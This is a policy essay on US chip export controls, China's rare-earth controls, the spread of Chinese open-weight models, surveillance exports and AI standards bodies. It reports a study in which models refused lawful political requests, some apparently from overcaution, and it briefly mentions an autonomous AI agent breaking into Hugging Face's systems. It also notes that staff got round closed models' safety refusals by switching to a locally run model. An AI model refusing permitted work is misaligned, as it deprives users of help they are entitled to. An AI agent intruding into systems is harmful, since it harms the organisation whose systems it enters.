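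Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a law that covered only shipments from American ports would miss them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to an item made abroad if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. Practically every advanced chip factory uses some. If a Taiwanese factory makes a chip on American machines and a Singaporean dealer sells it to a data centre in Malaysia, the dealer may need an American licence even though the chip never enters the United States. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended these controls to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment.

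### How to measure a chip

To decide which chips to control, BIS mainly uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. A chip can usually process twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit numbers, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same score for both. Nvidia's H200, for example, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,832 in both cases (1,979 × 8 or 989.5 × 16).

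The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 296 × 8 = 2,368, less than a sixth of the H200's.

Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send China any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some smaller chips with high performance for their area. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a ceiling for direct sales to China. The bureau will consider applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it moves data to and from memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It presumes denial for chips that reach either limit. The table applies the formula to four chips, using their makers' published specifications.

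| Chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review policy for direct sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The ceiling is just above the MI325X on both measures. BIS names that chip and the H200 as examples, so officials probably decided which chips to allow and then chose numbers to fit.

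TPP can be misleading because a chip's usefulness also depends on how fast it can fetch data from memory. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H200's TPP but five-sixths of its memory bandwidth. It is therefore poor for training large models but quite good for running trained ones, which is why some American officials wanted to stop its sale even though it fell below the 2023 threshold.

### From a ban to a 25% charge

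The first rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covered advanced chips, computers containing them and chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* called the controls "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". A chip needed a licence only if it had both high processing power and a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia slowed the connection, renamed the chips A800 and H800, and went on selling them to China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticised BIS for relying on connection speed, since a manufacturer could understate it or sell chips whose speed the buyer could adjust later.

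BIS dropped the connection test a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which extended the controls to the A800 and H800. The rule also required licences for exports to many more countries through which chips might reach China, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Nvidia responded with the H20.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which sorted countries into tiers and introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not rescind it for another eighteen months.

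Policy on the H20 changed even faster. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which stopped sales. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying H20s.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the government received 25%. The law firm Pillsbury describes the January 2026 licensing rule as implementing that announcement. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), at the same time the United States raised tariffs on chips defined by the same performance thresholds. BIS requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips in the United States, so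 chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country on their way to China, and the government can collect its share as an import tariff.

The licence also limits China to half as many units of a product as American customers receive. Exporters must show that Chinese orders won't delay American ones or take up factory capacity that American buyers need. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. BIS continued to presume denial if a Chinese company wanted the same H200 for a data centre outside China, so the company had a better chance of getting a licence for a data centre in China than for one abroad.

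### The November 2026 rule

The newest rule is BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Previously, American controls mainly covered who received a chip, so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not import. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to give BIS power over such rentals. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes the bill as an attempt to close a perceived "cloud loophole". The bill had not become law, so BIS used its existing power over the hardware. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre in any country now needs a licence if they know that it will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

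Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000, which equals about 758 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832) or 333 B200s. BIS adds up the chips in data centres that operate as a linked network. A Chinese company that rents 700 H200s in one Malaysian data centre stays below the limit, at about 11.1 million. If it rents 100 more in a linked centre in Thailand, the total rises to about 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, whose combined TPP is about 32 million. The limit would have stopped DeepSeek from renting that cluster without a licence, but smaller projects can stay below it.

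The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks videos on social media. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

BIS separately requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. BIS also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. A factory must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled AI chip, and there are now fewer ways to prove otherwise.

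Whether the rule applies depends on where the customer or its parent company is based, not on where the data centre is. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, instead describes it as covering data centres in the embargoed countries. The rule took effect on publication on 19 November, although the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported on 16 November that it took effect immediately. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

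BIS also formally repealed the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights. All five newly listed countries had been in that rule's middle tier, so the administration replaced Biden's limits on them with its own in a single document.

### How well have the controls worked?

China's small share of the world's new AI compute is consistent with the export controls working, but it doesn't show how large their effect is, because American companies would have outspent Chinese ones even without them.

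Chinese companies can now make better chips than the controls were supposed to allow. In 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, well beyond the limit of 14 to 16 nanometres that the United States had tried to impose (a smaller number means a more advanced process). They have more trouble making enough AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending the controls, so he had reason to give a low figure, but even a figure several times higher would have been small compared with Nvidia's output.

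CSIS also found that developers could get further by combining large numbers of weaker chips than the first rule accounted for. This wastes electricity, but China has relatively plenty of it.

Some American chips still reach China illegally. The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country the previous year, a wide range that mostly reflects how little is known about the trade. The newest case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head.

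After the first export controls, the Chinese company iFlytek rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Such rented capacity doesn't appear in import figures, and it has given China's developers more compute than China's own data centres provide.

A House committee found that by May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell (PBS News, 2026, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). Nearly a third of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. Yet few chips were delivered. Kessler told Congress in July that the quantity was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026,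 *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*), and by November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed a "paucity of orders" from Chinese companies trying to develop their own chips, and said China was probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Nvidia and AMD are unlikely to have asked to sell 3.4 million chips if they expected no customers, so other explanations deserve weight too. The Chinese government was pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, the licence conditions were intrusive, and some of the same companies could rent newer American chips abroad without either problem.

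### Do controls slow China or make it self-reliant?

Supporters of the controls argue that compute is the one input to AI that a government can deny to a rival. Training and running frontier models takes more compute each year, so the shortage should hurt China increasingly. If they are right, we would expect Chinese developers to keep smuggling and renting American chips, and to buy as many as they can whenever Washington relaxes the rules. We would also expect China's models to fall further behind as compute becomes more important.

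Critics say the controls gave Huawei demanding customers, which no subsidy could do. Before 2022, Chinese AI companies preferred Nvidia's chips and the software that runs on them, so Chinese chipmakers struggled to find such customers. Once the companies could no longer rely on Nvidia, they had to buy Chinese chips and help fix them. On this view, Chinese output should rise quickly, Chinese companies should decline American chips even when they are allowed to buy them, and Huawei should eventually compete with Nvidia in other countries.

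Each side has evidence for one of its predictions. The smuggling and renting show that Chinese developers still want American chips badly enough to take legal and financial risks. The critics correctly predicted that there would be few H200 orders, though this would be stronger evidence if companies had decided without government pressure. The November rule could have helped to distinguish between these explanations, because Chinese companies that lose their rented capacity have more reason to buy H200s. But they can't buy them unless Nvidia resumes shipments.

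Chinese models have stayed roughly half a year behind with far less compute. The shortage has not caused the gap to grow, as supporters of export controls expected, but China has not caught up either.

The critics also have to show that China would have been less determined to make its own chips without the controls. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad American controls, so the controls did not start the effort. They probably did make it more urgent and gave Chinese chipmakers customers.

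Export controls on chips and on chipmaking machines have different effects, though much of the argument treats them as the same. A ban on chips sends customers to Huawei, while a ban on machines limits how many chips Huawei's suppliers can make. Selling H200s while withholding the machines is meant to exploit this difference. In 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended selling weaker chips by saying it would keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. That could work only if China let its companies become dependent, which it evidently did not want to do. The machine controls have worked better because they restrict China's supply whether or not its companies want American chips.

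So far the controls have probably slowed China more than they have helped it. That could change if Chinese factories learn to make advanced chips in quantity without foreign machines. The United States would then have lost its Chinese customers and its leverage over China.

### China's controls on rare earths

China has a similar power over rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, weapons and industrial machines, including some that make chips. It refines around 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets that contain them. Some car factories abroad had to stop production within weeks. China used these controls to get American ones loosened. When the United States let Nvidia resume H20 sales that July, Lutnick said the chips had been part of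 a deal over magnets.

In October 2025 China announced much broader rules. They would require a licence even for some goods made outside China, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value or if the maker had used Chinese rare-earth technology. Uses in advanced chips and in AI with military potential would face individual review.

These rules look very much like American law. The provision on foreign-made goods resembles the foreign direct product rule. China also planned to deny licences to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and less than two weeks earlier BIS had extended its own blacklist to such companies through its Affiliates Rule. By the test that showed Venezuela had copied its tax blacklist, this is good evidence of copying. It doesn't count as American normative influence, because the United States never wanted China to accept the idea that a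 government may control foreign products because they contain or depend on its technology. But both powers now practise what China condemns as "unilateral coercive measures".

Trump and Xi met on 30 October 2025, and both governments then suspended their autumn measures for about a year. China kept the April licensing requirement. Its suspension of the October rules was due to end on 10 November 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the American half of the truce until 10 January 2027. That suggests the truce was still holding in November, although it doesn't prove that China extended its half for the same period. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and AsiaOne expected the future of the wider tariff truce to depend on that meeting.

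### Do controls win other governments over?

The United States has had the most success in persuading close allies to adopt export controls. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* explains that the 2024 rules rewarded countries such as Japan and the Netherlands with exemptions if they adopted matching controls. These two countries matter because their companies make machines that Chinese factories cannot easily replace. Both adopted controls that serve an American aim. But some US senators want to compel them to match American restrictions fully, which suggests that the Dutch and Japanese governments do not share Washington's view of the danger.

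Malaysia and Singapore are also cooperating. Singapore has investigated whether Megaspeed made false declarations about servers it exported to Malaysia, and Malaysia is checking whether the chips then went elsewhere. The Malaysian trade ministry said the country "will not allow itself to be used to get around export controls", according to the Associated Press. Malaysia may be accepting a norm that countries hosting data centres are responsible for where the chips go, but it could equally be afraid of losing its supply. In the November rule, BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip licensing and a lower status in the American system. If Malaysia kept checking after such threats ended, that would be a sign of real normative influence.

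BIS put both countries under the new licence requirement within days of their statements, despite the checking and Singapore's membership in Pax Silica. Other governments could conclude that cooperating and joining Pax Silica would bring them little benefit.

Brazil has more reason to feel wronged, because BIS did not explain why it listed the country. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) points to a data centre that TikTok plans to use, now under construction in the port of Pecém. Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, stresses that the rule is not an embargo, but it does let Washington approve or refuse sales by its own security criteria. It could affect a supercomputer that the Brazilian government wants to buy and private data centres that Brazil is encouraging with tax breaks. President Lula's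 government initially responded by assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026).

The exemption for American companies may cause the most lasting resentment. An American cloud company can bring advanced chips into São Paulo or Jakarta without a licence, while its Brazilian or Indonesian competitor has to wait for permission. The buyer's nationality now matters a great deal in Indonesia because the country plans to host so many Nvidia processors. The distinction makes sense for security, because BIS can punish an American company more easily. But it looks like commercial favouritism to a government that wants its own AI industry, and this strengthens China's case for digital sovereignty.

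American officials also give different reasons for the controls at different times. In the November rule, BIS warned of weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, dangers that most governments want to prevent. In the January rule, it cited the need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority", an aim that Brazil has no reason to share. A government can reasonably ask why chips too dangerous to pass through Malaysia become acceptable when Washington receives 25%. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. The November rule left unclear who was in charge, since Commerce issued it but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it.

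All this makes the controls look more like a bargaining tool than a norm, and governments that comply with them are mostly protecting their access to chips. The resentment helps China only if China can offer something better. Brazil and Indonesia cannot replace Nvidia with Huawei while Huawei struggles to supply China's own developers, so for now they can complain but still have to apply for licences. If Chinese output grows enough for large exports, they will be able to switch suppliers.

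## Whether countries that adopt a model adopt its norms

A country that switches from an American AI supplier to a Chinese one changes the contest over norms only if the product brings political influence with it. Many people assume that a country using another country's AI takes on some of the supplying country's values, has to follow some of its rules, or comes to depend on it.

A country that adopts another country's AI could take on its norms in three ways. A model may influence its users through its answers and refusals. A system such as facial recognition may let the government do things it could not do before, like identifying everyone at a protest. The supplier may also set conditions and threaten to withdraw the product if they are not met. Each of the three needs its own evidence, because a police force can buy Chinese cameras without adopting China's view of free speech, and a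 company can run a Chinese model for years without asking it about politics.

### How widely people use each country's models

The best figures on open-weight models come from Hugging Face, an American company that runs the main website where developers share them. CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, gives the download counts from Hugging Face's August 2026 report in *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Constellation Research quotes the same report's counts of derivatives, which are models that people make by retraining, compressing or otherwise altering an existing one.

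| Developer | Hugging Face downloads in 2026, as of August | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen models) | 2.045 billion | 151,448 |
| Google (all its open models) | 418 million | 82,506 |
| Meta (all its open models) | 227 million | about 58,000 |

The download counts cover the same period and website. But Google's and Meta's totals include every open model they publish, so their best-known families, Gemma and Llama, have fewer downloads than the table shows. Llama alone has about 32,000 derivatives, roughly a fifth as many as Qwen.

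Alibaba prefers a larger figure of 3 billion downloads. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Qwen reached it in six months, whereas CCPIT describes it as a cumulative total that includes other sites, such as China's ModelScope. Either way, it isn't comparable with the Google and Meta counts. Comparing it with Google's 418 million makes Qwen look seven times as popular, when the like-for-like ratio is about five.

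China's lead in open models is fairly new. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese open models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened the gap. By the spring of 2026, Hugging Face (2026) reported that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads, more than any other country's. Qwen has kept growing since and had more than 170,000 derivatives by the end of November, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

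### Why downloads are a weak measure of use

Download counts can misrepresent how many people a model affects. A software company's automatic test might download one model 200 times a day, while a ministry downloads another once and uses it to answer letters from a million citizens. After one day, the company's model would look 200 times as popular. AI World notes that some users also download a model repeatedly to raise its count. When researchers counted each user only once, the rankings changed, and large models such as DeepSeek-R1 turned out to be very popular.

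Many downloads are also of models that cannot express an opinion. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%. One small model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It turns sentences into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare, and it cannot answer questions about topics such as Taiwan. Qwen also includes very small models, so some of its 2 billion downloads are probably for similar uses.

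The biggest omission from Hugging Face's counts is closed models, which people use through an app or by sending requests to the developer's servers. Data on requests come closer to measuring use. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, listed six Chinese models as its most popular in the summer of 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 seventh. On Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* (龙) reports both figures. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare prices and switch models, while large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so its ranking probably overstates China's share of the whole market.

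Chinese models are therefore the most common foundation for people who build on open models, but the figures don't show whether they lead in AI use generally or how many governments use them. Their main attraction seems to be price. 凤凰网 gives list prices of $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that the model writes. A customer who chooses a model for its price hasn't expressed a view about how states should govern AI.

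### What a model says, and what it won't

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most careful recent experiment on political refusals. The researchers wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Some were for help expressing an opinion and others for help organising people, and both kinds included requests that supported the government and requests that opposed it. They set each request in China, in a foreign democracy and in a fictional place, changing only the names of the cities and the government, and gave the resulting 216 requests to ten models in English.

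| Models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set in a foreign democracy | Refused when set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one Chinese and one American | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution cannot explain why Chinese models refused many more of those about China. For example, Moonshot's Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. American models' responses were also more cautious when requests were about China, but the difference was much smaller.

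The Chinese models refused about 60% of requests to organise people and 33% of requests to express an opinion. They often refused to help organise people even in support of the government. This resembles earlier findings that Chinese internet censors tolerate a good deal of criticism but suppress collective action. But the models were less selective than human censors, and refused 42% of requests that only criticised the government. Yet when Liu and colleagues asked the models to sort the requests, three of the four correctly classified such criticism as not organising 95% of the time. Chinese companies may err on the side of refusal because they face worse consequences for permitting something forbidden than for refusing something harmless.

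Liu and colleagues repeated the test on the Chinese models in Chinese. The gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about a foreign country shrank from about 62 percentage points in English to about 20 in Chinese. Part of the reason is that the models more often evaded the question without openly refusing, which they did in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English. Counting these evasions as refusals widens the gap, but it stays smaller than in English. The Chinese-language results are preliminary.

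The study gives much less support to the broader claim that Chinese models are more restrictive about politics in general. In a separate comparison of harmful political and non-political requests, the Chinese models' extra tendency to refuse political ones was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when the researchers left out two of the American models. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) also found that overall refusal rates can be misleading. In tests based on Wikipedia articles between July and September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time, more than DeepSeek's 2.5% in English or 2.7% in Chinese. But the subjects refused were different. DeepSeek's included freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals, while those of GPT-5, which refused only 1.2% of the time, included political animosity.

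In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, the Chinese models refused 24% of requests about a foreign democracy. This may be the experiment's most important result for countries that import a model, because someone in Nairobi or Jakarta is more likely to want help with a local petition than with one in Shanghai. If the result holds in those places, Chinese models would sometimes refuse to help people with ordinary democratic politics when American models would help. But the two small open-weight models, one of which was Meta's Llama, refused nearly as often, so some of the refusals may come from clumsy caution and not Chinese politics.

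Liu and colleagues tested models, not people, so none of this shows that users come to agree with the model. A flat refusal may even have the opposite effect, because it shows users that somebody has restricted the model. Evasions and omissions are more likely to influence people because they are harder to notice. Liu and colleagues also cite research which found that state-controlled media in a model's training data can make it describe a government's leaders and institutions more favourably. Users who read such a description get no refusal that would alert them to the slant.

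### Can users train the slant away?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so a foreign ministry can change the model before using it. How much retraining helps depends on where the restriction is. A filter that the developer runs on its own servers is not part of the download, but a restriction the model learned during training is in every copy. Liu and colleagues could not separate these two sources of slant, and they did not test whether retraining removes it.

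In early 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square. It reported that the retraining worked, which suggests that a determined company can remove many refusals. But Perplexity was evaluating its own product, and independent evidence is scarce. Checking whether a model answers a question is also easier than checking whether the answer is still slanted. If the original developer filtered out material before training, as the Chinese data standard requires, a user who retrains the model has to supply the missing facts as well as remove its tendency to avoid them.

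Most users will probably not try to remove a model's political slant, because they retrain models for tasks unrelated to politics. The slant matters more in schools, newsrooms and public information services. A government that worries about it could use a Chinese model for medicine and a non-Chinese one for civics, since open-weight models are cheap enough to make this practical.

### What surveillance systems let a government do

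Facial recognition can change a country's politics without changing anyone's mind. A government that can identify protesters from street cameras can arrest them, whatever they think of the technology. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, studied who sells these systems, who buys them and when.

The researchers started with a Carnegie Endowment bibliography of AI surveillance, then searched surveillance companies' websites and news coverage for more sales. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. China had 250 and the United States 215. Companies do not announce every sale, and American companies might be reluctant to announce sales to dictators, so the researchers repeated their comparisons without the United States and got similar results.

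China exports a lot of everything, so a count of its facial recognition deals could simply reflect its overall trade. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared trade in facial recognition with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genomic products. Allowing for that trade, China was 47 percentage points more likely than other exporters to sell facial recognition to a given country. Autocracies and weak democracies were also 22 percentage points more likely than mature democracies to buy it from China, again relative to other technologies. American sales showed no such bias. Chinese aid did not explain the pattern, since countries that received more aid were no more likely to buy.

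Among the hundred largest economies, however, mature democracies bought more surveillance AI than the other countries, averaging about 18 deals each compared with 8.5. They also accounted for around half of China's export deals. Autocracies and weak democracies differed from them partly in when they bought.

Beraja and colleagues used a database of news reports to measure each country's protests, clashes and other political unrest each year. A substantial rise in unrest (one standard deviation) made an autocracy or weak democracy about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese facial recognition that same year. The estimate is only borderline statistically significant, but related results make it more convincing. Purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest or in mature democracies. Autocracies and weak democracies also did not buy more American facial recognition or other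 advanced Chinese products when unrest rose, though they did buy more Chinese weapons.

The demand for control seems to have come first. Frightened governments looked for surveillance tools, and China already had them because its own police had funded years of development. This is weak evidence of normative influence under the counterfactual test, since China didn't have to convince these governments that watching their opponents was acceptable.

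It is much harder to say whether the systems then changed politics. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, election quality fell further between the mid-2000s and about 2020 in those that bought more Chinese systems during unrest. Beraja and colleagues think the purchases and the decline may both have resulted from governments tightening control, so they do not conclude that the purchases caused the decline. Countries that bought American systems during unrest showed a similar but less certain decline, which also suggests that the buyer's intentions matter more than the seller's nationality.

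The technology might also help such governments survive. Only one of the 21 countries that bought more than the median amount during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. These numbers are very small, and rulers' determination to keep power could also explain the difference, since it would lead them both to buy the technology and to resist reform. If the technology does keep such rulers in office, China's exports could indirectly affect AI norms by leaving in place more governments that already prefer China's rules.

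### What a supplier can demand

The American government offers AI to foreign buyers as a package that it can promote, license and, if necessary, withhold. President Trump ordered the American AI Exports Program in July 2025, and the Commerce Department launched it that October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Groups of American companies propose "full-stack" packages that combine chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications for particular industries. The department adds the packages it selects to the program's "menu", which American officials can offer abroad.

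The companies also get faster decisions on export licences. Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains that the programme shuts out Chinese companies and technologies. The programme is also openly meant to spread American norms. William Kimmitt, the official in charge, said he wanted the world's AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the International Trade Administration, the Commerce Department agency that runs the programme.

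Companies submitted 78 applications by the deadline, and the International Trade Administration said in July that it would review each one (*Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026)). That total shows how many companies want government help to sell abroad, but it doesn't yet show how many governments want to buy, or whether buyers would accept any American value beyond the terms of the contract.

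China's open-weight offer works almost the opposite way. A ministry with suitable computers can download a model without negotiating with anyone, and the developer has no leverage over the ministry afterwards. This helps explain why the models spread so quickly, but it also means the Chinese government gains very little power over their users.

After an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company's staff asked closed frontier models to analyse the captured attack code, but the models' safety rules blocked the requests. The staff finished the work with a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines, The AI Wire reports. They used it to escape a supplier's restrictions, which is not the same as adopting China's restrictions.

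Many governments don't have suitable computers, and the Chinese offer can leave them more dependent. Rai notes that Alibaba sells Qwen through its cloud service to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa. Even if the model is free, a cloud provider can raise prices, suspend an account or obey an order from its own government. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, says China often supplies the infrastructure as well as the model, at little or no cost. She warns that poorer countries could end up with a "Huawei model on steroids", relying on Chinese equipment that doesn't work with American systems. Such reliance seems a more serious source of Chinese influence than the opinions in the models' answers, because moving a country's public services out of a data centre is much harder than replacing one model with another.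 Weinstein's warning is still a forecast, and she works for a congressional commission set up to assess risks from China.

### When governments restrict access

A supplier has power over its customers if it can cut them off, but doing so drives them away, as the American government learned when it blocked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It later lifted the order, though the Commerce Department can reimpose it. Fable then returned to general sale, and Anthropic resumed its plan to give Mythos to another 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Axios reports that the EU was still waiting for Mythos in early July but had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.

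Axios also reports that shared values and security interests are no longer enough for the White House, which now expects allies to show how they can help the United States win the AI race. An ally can meet this demand without moving closer to American views about free expression or AI safety.

The interruption probably helped Chinese developers. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, predicted that much of the world would now, "at least on the margin", prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier ones. The EU responded by stressing digital sovereignty. These reactions came in the first few weeks, and Khan's prediction can't be confirmed from the download figures because Qwen was already far ahead. Omran Sharaf, the UAE official who had asked for a say in American controls, thought it was too early to tell how the episode would affect his country's plans.

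China may want a similar power. *Exclusive-Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had spent a month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including some that companies had not yet released. The Ministry of Commerce held the meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (The News International, *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, 2026). Officials also considered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and worry about American models such as Mythos had made them more eager to protect China's own (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). The story relies on three unnamed people, and the officials were only weighing options.

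The talks have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing strong models. Z.ai, which took part in them, released the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, and Moonshot released those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Beijing has good reason to hesitate before banning open releases, because they made Chinese models popular abroad and a ban would undercut its complaint that the United States hoards technology. But it might decide that a model with dangerous hacking skills is too valuable or too risky to give away.

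If it did, foreign governments would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those models would fall further behind the frontier every month. A government that had chosen them to avoid American conditions would eventually have to accept somebody's conditions to get a better model.

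## Who writes the technical standards

Technical standards could spread a country's norms further than its products do, because competing suppliers follow the same standards. A technical standard is an agreed specification or procedure, such as a method for measuring how often a facial recognition system picks the wrong person. Companies can usually ignore a standard unless a law or contract refers to it. But engineers in many countries work from standards that few politicians read, so a government that got its idea of acceptable AI into a standard could influence states that had never debated it.

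### From proposal to publication

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created in 2017. Its members are national standards bodies, and each country has one vote.

A project usually starts with a proposal from a national body. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it, and at least five must promise to send experts. A working group then writes the text. Its convenor runs the meetings, and an editor turns the experts' comments into successive drafts. The whole committee comments on a later draft, and national bodies then vote on a "draft international standard" for twelve weeks. For example, the ballot on a guide to human oversight of AI was due to run from 24 November 2025 to 16 February 2026, according to the European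 Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. ISO listed 31 participating members in December 2020. If those 31 had all voted, eight votes against (about 26%) would have blocked a draft. China would have needed seven allies to block a draft and 23 to pass it.

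Other bodies have different voters.

| Body | Who votes | What a standard needs to pass |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, one per country | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | Governments, though companies can propose and draft | Normally consensus |
| IEEE, an engineers' association | Individual experts or companies, depending on the project | 75% of votes in favour |

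The people who draft standards have more influence than vote counts show. In SC 42, the chair, convenors and editors carry out the projects that members approve, according to its business plan (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). They have settled most of the wording by the time of the ballot, and a small country may have nobody with the time to read it closely.

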